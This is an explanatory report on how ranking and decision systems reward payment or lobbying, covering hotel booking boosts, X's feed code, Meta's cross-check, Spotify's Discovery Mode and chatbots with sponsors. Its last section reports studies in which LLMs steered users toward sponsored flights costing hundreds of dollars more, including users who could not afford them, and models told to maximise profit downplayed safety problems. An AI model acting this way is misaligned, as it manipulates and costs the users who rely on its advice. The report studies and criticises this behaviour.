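# Preventing AI decision systems from rewarding people who can pay or lobby them

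## What does it mean for a decision system to reward payment or lobbying?

A decision system is software that ranks, scores or chooses among people, organisations or products, with or without a human signing off. Booking sites use such systems to order hotels, foundations to score grant applications, and shops to respond to refund requests. The operator is the company or public body that runs the system and sets its aims. An applicant is anyone who wants a favourable decision, including a seller who wants a high rank. Some applicants will try to get the decision they want by paying or by pressing whoever decides, and some will succeed.

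Suppose a traveller searches a booking site for a room in Lisbon. The site's software ranks two hundred hotels, and the traveller will probably look at the first ten. The traveller takes the ranking as advice about which rooms fit the search. But the site makes its money from commission, and some hotels will pay a higher rate to appear further up.

A research foundation receives 400 applications for 40 grants, and its software scores each application against published criteria before the staff read any. Some applicants write their proposals alone over a weekend, while others work at universities that employ people to draft proposals.

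Another example is an online shop that promises to refund goods that arrive broken and has an AI agent handle the requests. Two customers receive the same kettle with the same crack. One asks for a refund once and gives up when the agent refuses. The other writes six times and threatens a bad review.

Each of these operators has said, more or less clearly, which facts should decide the outcome: how well the room fits the search, how good the research is, or whether the kettle arrived broken. Merit means the facts that should decide the outcome under the system's stated purpose.

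### LLMs, system prompts and AI agents

A formula that combines price, location and guest reviews may be enough to rank hotels. Grant scoring and refunds involve reading, so an operator can use a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a large amount of text to continue the text it is given. This lets it answer questions, score essays or draft replies. In a refund case, the model receives the shop's refund policy, the order record and the customer's fifth angry message as text in the same input, and any of them can affect its output.

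Operators steer an LLM mainly through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the software places before each conversation. Anthropic's Claude documentation page *System prompts* describes the one used in the company's own apps, which supplies current information, such as the company's latest products, and encourages certain behaviour, such as discussing topics factually. Users normally do not see these instructions. Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt, and ITPro called this a rare move for the industry in *Anthropic wants to demystify the inner workings of its Claude AI models*.

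OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a scheme in which every instruction has an authority level and the model should follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. Under such a scheme, an operator whose instructions rank above the customer's can determine much of the model's behavior before the customer writes anything, within any limits the model's developer sets.

An AI agent is an LLM that can take actions, such as issuing refunds or buying goods, as well as answer questions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists its parts as a model, instructions and a set of tools, which might look up an order or send a payment. A simple chatbot is not an agent, because its LLM does not control what happens next. OpenAI gives refund approval as an example of work that suits an agent, since it requires judgement and exceptions that a fixed checklist handles badly.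 Relying on judgement also leaves the agent open to influence. One prompt template in the guide has slots for the customer's name, length of membership and most common complaints, and includes an instruction to thank the customer for being loyal. This is ordinary customer service, but it gives the model facts that are irrelevant to deciding, for example, whether a kettle arrived cracked.

The favour may come from a part of the system outside the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, a program that turns inputs into outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as user interfaces and content filters. For example, a ranking model may score every hotel accurately while separate code adds points for hotels that pay more, so testing only the model would not reveal the problem.

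### The definition

We can write the decision as D(m, p, c), where m is the applicant's merit, p is what the applicant pays or spends to get the decision, and c is contact, meaning the messages, calls and meetings through which the applicant presses the case. The system rewards payment if raising p while m and c stay fixed moves D in the applicant's favour, and it rewards lobbying if raising c while m and p stay fixed does the same.

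The main difficulty in telling whether a system rewards payment or lobbying is holding merit fixed. A hotel that climbs a ranking because it bought better mattresses and guests sleep well has raised its merit and should rank higher, but one that climbs because it agreed to a commission of 18% instead of 15% has only paid more. A correlation between money and rank is therefore weak evidence, since expensive hotels may simply be better. An auditor can get clearer evidence from a paired test, submitting two cases that are identical except for payment, status or contact and comparing the decisions.

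A system can meet the definition whatever its operator intends, and even if it holds no record of payments. Software can't measure merit directly, so it relies on evidence such as the text of a proposal, photographs of a room, or past sales. People can spend money to improve that evidence without changing the underlying facts.

Whether it is objectionable for a decision system to reward payment or lobbying depends on what the decision is for and what the operator has told people about it. In an openly auctioned advertising slot, payment is the stated criterion and the highest bidder wins. An operator is at fault when it presents a ranking as a judgement of merit but lets payment change it. The same boost for the same hotel can be acceptable in a box headed "advertisement" and deceptive in a list headed "best match". Disclosure doesn't make every such practice acceptable. A hospital that publicly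 sold places in its emergency queue would deceive nobody, but it would fail to treat the most urgent patients first, which is the purpose of the queue.

Applicants can get their way by three routes:

- **Paying the operator.** The hotel offers a higher commission, or a company pays to have its product shown. Bribes belong here too.
- **Spending on one's own application.** The university hires a grant writer, or the hotel a photographer. The operator receives nothing and may not know.
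- **Petitioning.** A petitioner contacts the system or its operator to change a decision, often repeatedly. This costs time and nerve more than money, though people with money can hire someone to do it.

An operator can prevent direct payments by refusing the money, but this doesn't stop applicants from hiring a grant writer, whose fee never goes to the operator.

Petitioning is the hardest of these to judge, because contact can carry real information. Suppose the refund agent turns down the kettle because the courier's record shows no damage. The customer then sends a photograph of the crack, and the agent pays. What happened to the kettle has not changed, but c has gone up and D has changed with it, so under a literal reading of the definition, the system has rewarded lobbying. Yet appeals are meant to correct errors like this one. When D changes after contact, we therefore need to ask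 whether the contact brought a fact that bears on merit, as the photograph did, or only more pressure, as a sixth message repeating the fifth would. Even when contact brings a relevant fact, some unfairness remains, because a customer with a cracked kettle who gave up after one refusal gets no refund.

The operator may not be able to solve the problem by ignoring everyone who asks. Milgrom and Roberts (1990), two economists who studied how employees lobby their managers, found in *Bargaining Costs, Influence Costs, and the Organization of Economic Activity* that this remedy often fails. Managers depend on other people for information, and those people often have a stake in the decision. Even if a manager announces in advance that no plea will count, the manager will want to act on a relevant fact once it turns up. Employees foresee this, so they keep pleading.

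### A worked example

Five applicants, V, W, X, Y and Z, compete for two places. Their merit is 90, 85, 80, 75 and 70 respectively, and the system's score equals merit unless somebody pays. Without payment, V and W win, with a combined merit of 175. The operator then starts selling a 12-point ranking boost.

| Applicant | Merit, no boosts | Score if only X buys | Score if W and X buy | Score if all five buy |
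|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 90 (wins) | 90 (wins) | 90 | 102 (wins) |
| W | 85 (wins) | 85 | 97 (wins) | 97 (wins) |
| X | 80 | 92 (wins) | 92 (wins) | 92 |
| Y | 75 | 75 | 75 | 87 |
| Z | 70 | 70 | 70 | 82 |
| Winners' total merit | 175 | 170 | 165 | 175 |

If only X buys the boost, X displaces W and the winners' total merit falls to 170. Whoever relied on the ranking bears that five-point loss. W's obvious response is to buy a boost too, which pushes out V, the best of the five applicants, and lowers the total to 165. V must then pay to regain a place that V had earned on merit alone. Once all five have paid, the ranking returns to its original order and the operator keeps five fees.

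An auditor who arrived at that last stage and compared the winners with their merit would find a perfect match, even though the result still depends on payment. If W alone lost the boost, W would fall to 85, behind X on 92 and Y on 87, and lose the place. The apparently harmless result also requires that everyone can afford the fee, and if W cannot, the system has in effect sold W's place.

The size of the boost matters too. Four points would lift X to 84, one point short of W, so nobody's place would change. The system would then reward payment if D stands for the score, but not if D stands for the place, so auditors have to specify which one they are measuring. If the competitors were closer, the same four points would decide who wins.

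### Rent-seeking and influence activities

When all five pay and the order stays the same, whether anything is wasted depends on what they paid for. Milgrom and Roberts point out that a monetary bribe is in itself only a transfer from one party to another. On their account, the damage comes from distorted decisions and, once corruption is widespread, from the loss of trust. Spending on applications, however, can use up skilled work. If each of the five had gained 12 points by hiring a consultant for a month, the order would still be the same, and five months of skilled work would have gone into preserving it.

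Economists call this rent-seeking, which means using resources to win a privilege instead of to produce something. In *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, Tullock (2003) recalls developing the idea for a 1967 article. Other economists had estimated the harm from monopoly in the United States at only 0.07% and 0.01% of national product, and Tullock suspected that they had left out the cost of getting the monopoly. A firm that stands to gain $100 by driving out its rivals will spend up to $99 to do so. If it spends $99, its accounts show a profit of only $1, and the monopoly looks trivial. Tullock compared this with theft, where the thief invests in stealing and the householder invests in not being robbed. V, who pays to keep a place already earned, is in the householder's position.

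The name came from Krueger's *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974), a study of import licences, where all three routes were in use well before software made such decisions. Where governments handed out licences in proportion to a firm's capacity, a firm could get more of them by building more plant even while its existing plant stood idle, a clear case of spending on the application. Where officials decided case by case, business people travelled to the capital, or moved their firms there, to press their claims. Others paid bribes or gave jobs to officials' relatives. Krueger also doubted that a bribe is only a transfer, because if government posts bring in bribes, people will spend years on education, or sit unemployed, in the hope of getting one of those posts.

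In Krueger's model, people keep joining the contest until it pays no better than ordinary work. Suppose a foundation offers two grants worth $50,000 each, an application costs $5,000 to prepare, and every applicant has an equal chance. With twenty applicants, each breaks even on average, and together they spend $100,000, as much as the grants are worth. The foundation could limit who may apply, but Krueger saw that restricting entry would openly favour one group, while leaving it open would waste applicants' effort.

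How much people spend in this way is less certain. Krueger put the value of such rents at 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and the value of import licences alone at about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968. As the economist David Henderson notes in an encyclopedia entry, Krueger did not estimate how much of this value people used up in pursuing the rents, and Tullock later held, tentatively, that spending on rent-seeking in democracies is not very large. Her percentages are therefore closer to an upper limit on the waste from the rents she counted than to a measurement of it.

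Krueger and Tullock were writing about governments, whereas many operators of decision systems are companies. Milgrom and Roberts argue that any central authority with discretion, public or private, attracts people who try to sway it. Inside a firm, candidates for promotion build up their credentials at the expense of their current work, and employees distort or withhold information from their managers. Economists call these efforts influence activities. Milgrom (1988), in *Employment Contracts, Influence Activities, and Efficient Organization Design*, concluded that an efficient organisation limits its decision makers' discretion, especially over decisions that strongly affect who gets what but otherwise matter little to the organisation.

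A refund for a kettle fits that description well, and a fixed rule would spare everyone the six messages. The choice of which research to fund fits it badly, because choosing well is the foundation's whole purpose. Limits on discretion have drawbacks even where they suit the decision. Milgrom and Roberts count among influence costs the bad decisions an organisation makes when it restricts communication and leaves available information unused. If a shop forbids its agent to reopen a case, persistent customers can't wear the agent down, but the agent will also turn away the customer with the photograph.

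## How far does payment move sellers and speakers up a platform's ranking?

A platform with thousands of hotels or posts has to choose which to show first. It could sort them by price or review score, an order anyone could check. Many platforms instead use a recommender, a decision system that combines many pieces of information into one score per item and shows the highest scores first, often under a label such as "recommended". The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority, in *Do Ranking Boosts Harm Consumers and Competition?* (2023), points out that such a score leaves room for paid placement. Customers would notice if a hotel paid to move up a list sorted by price, because an expensive room would appear among cheaper ones, but nobody outside the company can be sure why a hotel ranks where it does on a combined score.

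### Where payment enters the score

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), two researchers at the University of St. Gallen, traced how the version released in September 2025 builds a score. The software gathers about 1,700 posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers, and drops any older than 48 hours. A trained model then predicts the probability of 15 reactions to each post, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The basic score is a weighted sum:

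S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Here each p is the predicted probability of one reaction, and each w is the weight X gives that reaction. Further rules then adjust the score. The default settings multiply it by 0.75 if the post is from a stranger and by 0.75 if it is a reply, so a stranger's reply keeps 0.5625 of its score. The software puts the posts in order and inserts advertisements at fixed positions.

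An operator can sell prominence in a ranked list by reserving a slot, multiplying the buyer's score, or telling the model who has paid. The buyer of a reserved slot appears there no matter how low their ordinary score is. Most advertising works this way, and reserved slots are the easiest of the three to label.

A multiplier scales the score an item has already earned. If an operator multiplies paying accounts' scores by 4, a post that scored 0.20 rises to 0.80 and overtakes every unpaid post that scored between 0.20 and 0.80. A post that scored 0.01 rises only to 0.04 and probably stays near the bottom. The customer sees paid and unpaid items mixed together in one list.

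When payment is an input to the model, the model learns its effect from past data on how paid status relates to likes and replies, and nobody sets it by hand. Paid status may raise a score, lower it, or have a different effect for each user. Someone reading the code can see that paid status is an input, but they need a paired test that changes only paid status to find out what it does.

### Hotels that pay a higher commission

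The Danish authority measured multiplier-style boosts on a large hotel booking site. In autumn 2020 it ran 785 automated searches across 68 cities and recorded 47,673 hotels. It used a blank browser, so the results show what an unknown visitor from Denmark would see without personalisation.

The site sold two kinds of boost. Hotels got a permanent boost by joining a partner programme and paying a higher commission, advertised as three extra percentage points. They could also turn a temporary boost on and off and target it at particular groups of customers. About 37% of hotels had the permanent boost, but they accounted for 85.5% of the listings on the first page of 25. In the cities with the most hotels, their share was 94.6%. Only 4.3% of hotels used a temporary boost at any point during the study, but 18.9% of listings in the top five places had one.

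Because popular hotels might rank well without a boost, the authority fitted a regression that predicts a hotel's rank from its boosts, price, review score, number of reviews and other characteristics. It then calculated where an average hotel in a large city would appear depending on which boosts it bought.

| What the hotel does | Predicted rank | Page of results | Chance of reaching the first page |
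|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 397 | 16 | 0.4% |
| Discounts its price | 359 | 15 | 0.6% |
| Buys the permanent boost | 257 | 11 | 1.6% |
| Buys the temporary boost | 176 | 8 | 2.6% |
| Buys both boosts | 114 | 5 | 8.7% |

Together, the two boosts raise the average hotel 283 places, from page 16 to page 5, where few travellers will ever look. They divide the hotel's rank by about 3.5, and this ratio matters more than the number of places. If it held nearer the top, a hotel in 35th place would move to 10th, which would bring it many more guests.

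The authority had only public data, so these estimates may be wrong. It had no data on each hotel's clicks, complaints or refund requests, and it used the number of reviews as a rough proxy for demand. If hotels that buy boosts also attract more clicks for reasons not captured in the data, the regression estimate for the boost includes some of the effect of that popularity, and the boost's true effect is smaller than the table shows.

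To test how a higher ranking affects sales, the authority ran an experiment with 1,114 people who were interested in visiting Berlin. Each chose from a list of 50 real hotels on a page that imitated a booking site, with a chance to win a voucher for the hotel they picked. The researchers randomly selected some hotels for a 10% price cut, some for a move up the list by 10 or 20 places, and some for both, and left half unchanged. Random assignment removes the problem of hidden popularity, because the boosted hotels were no better on average than the others.

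The boost had 4.1 times the effect of the discount. A rise of 10 places had 3.5 times the discount's effect, and a rise of 20 places had 5 times. These ratios compare coefficients in a statistical model of people's choices, so they don't mean that boosted hotels sold four times as many rooms. The boosted hotels also carried a small marker, which may have attracted some people by itself. Still, these results would give a hotel manager good reason to spend money on rank before cutting prices.

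The guest loses from that choice. On a room that costs 1,000 kroner, a 10% discount takes 100 kroner off the guest's bill. Three extra percentage points of commission cost the hotel 30 kroner, which goes to the platform. The authority expects spending on boosts to push room prices up, and it found no clear benefit for consumers.

On the first page for the largest cities, paying hardly changed the order of hotels, but a hotel that stopped paying would have dropped behind the others. These hotels were already in nearly the same situation as the five applicants who had all bought the 12-point boost.

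### Hotels that are cheaper elsewhere

A hotel's prices on other sites can also affect the platform's income. If guests find a room on Booking.com and then book it more cheaply on the hotel's own website, Booking.com earns nothing. Some hoteliers said in interviews that on their own websites they charge the platform's price minus half the commission, which splits the saving with the guest.

Hunold, Kesler and Laitenberger (2018), in *Hotel Rankings of Online Travel Agents, Channel Pricing, and Consumer Protection*, tested whether a hotel falls in the rankings when it is listed cheaper on other websites. They collected daily results from Booking.com, Expedia and the price-comparison site Kayak between July 2016 and January 2017. The data covered more than 18,000 hotels in 250 cities, and one offer in four was cheaper on the hotel's own site, according to *Hotels Get Worse Rankings When Listed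 Cheaper on Other Websites*, a summary by ZEW, the economic research institute that led the work.

In their main test, the economists compared each hotel with itself on different dates to remove the effect of lasting differences such as location. When a hotel's price on the platform was 10% above the price on its own website, the hotel ranked about one place lower on Booking.com and about three places lower on Expedia. Joining Booking.com's Preferred Partner Program, which usually means paying a higher commission, was associated with a rise of about 75 places, a large move given that the average position in the Booking.com data was 108. Some of that rise may come from other improvements that hotels made when they joined.

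The platforms may impose the small penalty for lower prices elsewhere deliberately, to push down hotels that undercut them, or it may arise because they rank hotels by how likely a visitor is to book through the platform, which falls when the same room is cheaper somewhere else. Hunold and colleagues included recent bookings in their model but couldn't fully measure that likelihood, so they couldn't separate the two explanations. The second is compatible with Booking.com's earlier promise to several European competition authorities that it would not tie rank directly to prices elsewhere.

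The hotel ranking depends on the platform's income as well as the traveller's interests. It also discourages hotels from offering a lower price elsewhere, much as price parity clauses do. These contract terms forbid hotels to undercut the platform, and several European countries have banned them.

Moving up one place matters little far down the list and more at the top. Hunold and colleagues cite Ursu (2018), who found that only 34% of users on one booking site sorted or filtered the results. Ursu also used random changes in Expedia's order to show that hotels nearer the top got more clicks, but that position made no difference to whether people booked once they had opened a hotel's page. A boost therefore seems to draw travellers' attention to a hotel but not to persuade them to book it.

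### Paying accounts on X

Twitter's blue checkmark used to mean that the company had verified an account as authentic and notable, but on X anyone can buy one with a Premium subscription. The code that X published in March 2023 multiplied the scores of these paying accounts by 4 for users who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. It also exempted their posts from the usual rule that a post could reach a stranger only if someone in the stranger's network had liked it or followed its author.

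Bekavac and Mayer found that none of these boosts runs in the 2025 release. X removed the multipliers, and the exemption for verified authors remains in files that no active part of the feed uses. The release has roughly 615,000 lines, and an auditor who only searched it for rules about verification could easily report a boost that X had abandoned. Bekavac and Mayer avoided this by working backwards from the finished feed and keeping only the code that could affect it.

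Payment could still affect ranking, because the software passes each author's paid status to the ranking model as an input. X has published neither the model nor the values of the weights that combine its predictions, so it is unclear how much, if at all, paid status raises a post's score. In the same release, the service that sends push notifications still uses an older component that puts paying accounts' posts first by default. Companies can change such defaults when they run the software, so the code alone doesn't show what users received.

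The 2025 release is also no longer the newest. PPC Land reported that X published a rewritten system in January 2026, built on the design of its Grok language model. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse this version. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from a German media research institute, argues that political preferences once visible in the source code are now inside the trained model. Any preference for paying accounts would be just as hard to find in the new code.

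Studies of what users saw have reached different conclusions. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examined the feed shortly before Twitter became X in 2023 and found that paid verification had no detectable effect on how many users saw an account's posts, after allowing for the account's politics and style of posting. An interaction with Elon Musk, the owner, was associated with about four more exposures per 1,000 users, an advantage that came from status or closeness to the operator rather than payment.

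*In Bad Faith* (2026) looked at replies under popular posts by news organisations and governments. Replies from verified accounts appeared at position 32.8 on average, compared with 59.8 for unverified accounts. The gap is large, but verified users may also reply sooner or have more followers, and the comparison doesn't control for such differences. The findings can both be right, because X may order replies differently from the main feed and has changed its software many times since 2023. Together they don't give a reliable estimate of how much a subscription improves ranking today.

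The European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly over the checkmark's misleading design, but that decision did not concern ranking.

### Prominent accounts on Facebook and Instagram

Platforms also favour famous or powerful people, whether or not they pay. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has a programme called cross-check that protects selected accounts from mistaken removals. It keeps their posts visible when an ordinary user's would have disappeared, but it doesn't raise them in the feed.

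*Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* (2022), by the Oversight Board that Meta created to review its moderation, describes how Meta delays removing posts by users on its cross-check lists. Meta usually removes an ordinary user's post when a first check finds that it breaks the rules, but a listed user's post stays up while Meta's staff look again, and it can go through up to five reviews before it comes down. Decisions took more than five days on average, about 12 days for posts from the United States, and 222 days in one case. Late removal may achieve little because most views come soon after posting. A Brazilian football star's post of another person's intimate images, shared without consent, drew 56 million views before Meta removed it, according to an internal review that *The Guardian* reported.

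The lists include governments, news organisations, businesses and creators. Meta told the Oversight Board that it considers factors such as advertising spending when it decides whether an account fits a category. An advertiser listed for its spending has benefited from payment, unlike a head of government, who is listed because of status. Meta also considers the seniority of the executives who would have to deal with a mistake. The Board concluded that an important purpose of the lists was to avoid provoking people who could reach those executives or cause a public row. These people get the benefits of lobbying without contacting Meta, because it accommodates them before they complain.

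The case for extra review is serious. Meta acted on posts about 100 million times a day, so even 99% accuracy would leave a million mistakes a day. For accounts on the lists, reviewers reversed the first finding in 30% to 90% of cases, depending on the period. Without the extra review, many of these users would have lost posts that broke no rule.

But ordinary users suffer the same mistakes. Meta introduced a second form of cross-check that can select any user's post for review, and reviewers reversed 70% to 80% of the findings they examined under it. Those posts were not guaranteed a review, because Meta had too few reviewers and gave the listed accounts priority. If nobody reviewed a post within two to four days, Meta carried out the original penalty.

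The Board wanted Meta to separate accounts that deserve protection for human rights reasons from those it protects for business reasons. Meta agreed to do so "wherever possible", but said the line would sometimes be blurred. It refused to let users apply for a place, arguing that people would try to game the process. In April 2024 it renamed the list-based programme Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

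### Songs that earn a lower royalty

Spotify sells prominence through its Discovery Mode programme. An artist's team picks songs to promote, and Spotify adds that choice as a signal to the algorithms that select music for listeners. This makes Spotify more likely to recommend the songs but doesn't guarantee it. Discovery Mode applies in Radio, Autoplay and Mixes, which play music that the listener hasn't individually chosen. The artist's team pays nothing in advance, but Spotify keeps 30% of the recording royalties from streams of the selected songs in those places.

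The commission reduces $100 of earnings from these streams to $70, so the song needs about 43% more of them to earn the same amount (1 ÷ 0.7 ≈ 1.43). Extra listening elsewhere on Spotify, for example by new fans who look up the artist, would lower that figure.

In a letter to two members of the US Congress, Spotify (2021) reported that artists in its pilot had gained over 40% more listeners on average. This isn't comparable with the 43%, which counts streams in Radio and Mixes, not listeners. Spotify also gave no comparison with similar artists who stayed out, and labels presumably chose songs they expected to do well. Spotify has not published how much the signal changes a song's place in the queue, so there is no estimate comparable to the Danish one.

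Spotify says that it reduces the promotion when listeners skip a song, so payment can't keep an unpopular track in circulation for long. The hotel boosts may have a similar limit if low demand lowers a hotel's ranking. But payment can still decide which song plays among the many that a listener would tolerate equally well.

A subscriber sued Spotify in November 2025, calling the programme a modern form of "payola", the practice of paying radio stations for airplay. Spotify called the suit nonsense and said that it discloses the feature and doesn't sell plays, Rolling Stone India reported. On 30 April 2026 a federal judge sent the dispute to arbitration and dismissed the class claims, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in 'payola' lawsuit*. The judge did not decide whether Spotify had misled listeners.

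### Do good sellers or newcomers buy the boosts?

Paid prominence has a respectable economic defence. A seller with a good product gains more from being noticed, because satisfied customers return and tell their friends, so that seller should be willing to pay more for a first sale than one whose customers never come back. If so, the platform can learn something new about a product's quality from how much its seller will pay.

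But profit margins also determine what a seller can pay. Suppose two hotels both charge €100 a night and pay 15% commission. One spends €50 per guest on staff, cleaning and breakfast and keeps €35, while the other spends €70 and keeps €15. The hotel that spends less could pay 20 percentage points more commission and still keep as much as its rival, though its guests may well have a worse stay. This matters most where customers rarely return, as with tourists who visit a city once.

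The Danish data give the quality argument only modest support. An average eligible hotel in a large city had a predicted 82% chance of having the permanent boost. That chance rose to 85% for a hotel with a review score one point higher on the ten-point scale, and to 90% for one that was twice as expensive. The programme also required a minimum review score, which excluded about 6% of hotels. The final ranking had almost no correlation with review scores.

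Evidence from X suggests that payment is not a sign of quality. *In Bad Faith* reports that verified accounts had a higher rate of bad-faith replies than unverified ones, although the sample covers only heavily discussed posts from official and news accounts.

In the Danish data, boosts mostly added to the lead that established hotels already had. The hotels that bought boosts already had more reviews, and belonging to a chain doubled the predicted chance of buying a temporary boost, from 4% to 8%. This weakens another defence of boosts, which is that they help newcomers. A temporary boost could still give a new hotel a start, because hotels with more reviews ranked much higher and a new hotel can't collect reviews if nobody sees it.

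Spotify's case is somewhat stronger. Artists pay out of later royalties, so a musician with no savings can take part, and Spotify reported that streams rose 1.5 times as much for artists with under a million monthly listeners as for those with more. But only the top 7,000 artists had more than a million, so the group below them included many successful professionals. Spotify also now requires at least 25,000 monthly listeners, which excludes most musicians who are just starting.

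Music Business Worldwide's *Indie labels loathe Spotify's Discovery Mode* reports opposition to the programme from independent labels and support from distributors that serve self-releasing artists, such as TuneCore. IMPALA, a European association of independent music companies, complains in *Combating the Emergence of a Two Tier Industry* (2025) that such tools take revenue from artists in return for unclear benefits. Both sides could be right about their members' experience, since an artist who joins early gains an advantage but loses it as competitors join.

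A platform can also give unknown sellers a trial without charging them. *Platform Power Struggle*, a study of Spotify's playlists from 2017 to 2020, found that the company used its growing playlist space to test proportionately more songs from independent labels, whose share of the promotion on its new-music playlists rose from 38% to 55%. The independent labels did not have to buy a ranking boost to be heard, though Spotify had its own reason to promote them, since doing so weakened the major labels' hold over the service.

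## Do chatbots put sponsors ahead of users?

A chatbot asked to suggest a hotel usually names only one or two, with a reason for each. A sponsor included in the answer therefore has few competitors, whereas users of a booking site can scroll past the hotels at the top of the list. According to *Monetizing Intelligence* by Ji, Xu and Feng (2026), OpenAI reported in August 2026 that advertising in ChatGPT was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

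### Where money can enter an answer

The simplest arrangement puts a labelled advertisement beside the answer and keeps it out of the text the model reads. This works like a reserved slot in a ranked list, and the answer should be the same whether or not anyone bought the space. Running the same questions with and without the advertisement can test this.

The separation fails if the advertisement gets into the model's input, where it can affect the answer even if nobody tells the model to promote anything.

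An operator can also name its sponsors in the system prompt and ask the model to favour them. This is cheap and takes effect at once, and users can't see the instruction. Some companies write rules to prevent such favouritism, for example that an assistant should not mention higher-commission rooms first. But according to *TourMart* (2026), which proposes a way to audit travel assistants, outsiders can't check these rules either, and the rules can stop working unnoticed when the model changes.

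An operator may be able to bias a chatbot's advice without naming a sponsor in the prompt. In tests for *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), models told to maximise profitability accepted expert reassurances they would otherwise have questioned, rated problems as less severe and withheld recommendations to escalate them, although the prompt never told them to ignore safety. The tests covered safety and compliance, not shopping, but they suggest that ordinary business language could be enough to bias a chatbot's advice.

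Computer scientists have also proposed auctions for the generated text itself. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving each possible next token a probability. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting et al., 2024) proposes letting advertisers bid for influence over these probabilities. Suppose two hotels each supply a model. The first hotel's model gives that hotel's name a probability of 0.9 as the next token, and the second hotel's model gives the same name 0.1. If the auction averages the two probabilities in proportion to the bids, equal bids produce 0.5, and the result rises to 0.7 if the first hotel bids three times as much as the second. The proposal was aimed mainly at writing advertisements, which readers know are trying to sell something. If a chatbot used the same method when giving advice, there would be no separate advertisement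 to label.

A company could also favor a sponsor by altering the model's internal activity. Researchers can sometimes find the pattern of activity inside a model that corresponds to a concept and strengthen it while the model writes, a technique called activation steering. If a company did this for a sponsor's brand, the system prompt would contain no sign of it. The company would first have to find a usable pattern for each sponsor, which is hard.

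A chatbot can favour a sponsor through the questions it asks. Suppose a user wants a laptop, and the sponsor's laptop has a long battery life but a poor screen. The chatbot asks how long the battery has to last but never asks about the screen. Based on the user's truthful answer, the sponsor's laptop appears to be the best match. An auditor who compared the recommendation with the user's stated needs would find nothing wrong, because the chatbot's questions determined which needs the user stated.

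### Two flights to Mumbai

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how 23 LLMs behave when the system prompt names sponsors. Each model acted as the assistant on a flight-booking site that had a sponsorship agreement with three randomly chosen airlines. The prompt suggested favouring these airlines but did not require it. A user then asked for help getting from New York to Mumbai. The model could see two flights with comparable schedules, a sponsored one at $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one at about $500 to $700. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, type of user and style of reasoning.

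In the April 2026 version of the paper (an August revision changed some figures), 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The sponsored flight costs about $750 more on average. If every traveller took the advice, Grok's users would pay an average of about $620 more than the cheaper fare, and Claude's about $210 more. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

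The models also recommended the sponsored option more often to users who seemed rich (64.1% of the time) than to users who seemed poor (48.6%). The researchers signalled wealth through the user's occupation and circumstances. Gemini 3 Pro never recommended the more expensive flight to users who seemed poor, so its average of 37% implies a rate of about 74% for users who seemed rich.

Letting a model reason in writing before it answered widened this gap. Reasoning raised the sponsored rate by 17.5 percentage points for well-off users and lowered it by 9 points for poorer ones, though the decrease was within the margin of error. Perhaps reasoning helps a model work out who can afford the fare.

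Some of the difference between rich and poor users may arise because models treat wealth as a sign that someone wants to spend more, rather than because of sponsors. In 325,000 experiments on 13 models, researchers at Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University gave AI agents fictional profiles of the people they were shopping for. Claude Opus 4.8 recommended flights that cost $198 more on average for wealthy profiles than for low-income ones, according to The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026). Sponsors that charge high prices would benefit if models steer wealthy users toward expensive options, even if sponsorship isn't the cause.

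Larger models did not reliably treat users better than smaller ones. They treated users much better in the Claude and Gemini families and slightly better in the GPT family, but worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families.

### Does a higher commission buy more recommendations?

To separate the user's interests from the company's, Wu and colleagues ran a version of the test that specified the user's wealth and the site's commission. They modelled the probability that an LLM recommends the sponsored flight as:

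P = σ(α + β(cₙ − cₛ)/w + γrcₛ)

Here cₛ and cₙ are the prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights, w is the user's wealth, r is the commission rate on the sponsored flight, and σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. α is the model's baseline tendency to recommend the sponsored flight, β is its sensitivity to what the user loses as a share of their wealth, and γ is its sensitivity to what the company earns. An extra $750 is 15% of the wealth of someone with $5,000 but less than 0.4% for someone with $200,000, so a model with a high β would recommend the cheaper flight to the first person much more often.

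Most models responded to the user's loss. They responded less consistently to the commission, although some already recommended the sponsor so often that a higher commission could hardly raise the rate. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated this part on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old OpenAI model, with 100 trials for each combination. The table shows the share of trials in which the model recommended the sponsored flight.

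| Commission | User has $500 | User has $5,000 | User has $50,000 | User has $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15% | 71% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% | 10% | 70% | 84% | 88% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 82% | 90% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured sellers for being sponsors, but multiplying the commission by 20 made almost no difference. The user's wealth had a very large effect. On the hotel sites, by contrast, a higher commission bought a higher rank. A chatbot's operator could still sell favourable treatment to the highest bidders by listing only them as sponsors.

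Concern for poor users did not fully explain why the models recommended sponsored flights to them less often. When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the average rate of sponsored recommendations fell to 21.4%, and some models reasoned that recommending an unaffordable flight was unlikely to produce a sale. The average was higher, at 31.5%, when the user could afford neither flight, although buying the more expensive sponsored ticket would have put the user further into debt. Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning, recommended that ticket to poorer users in 93% of those trials.

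### Travellers who have already chosen

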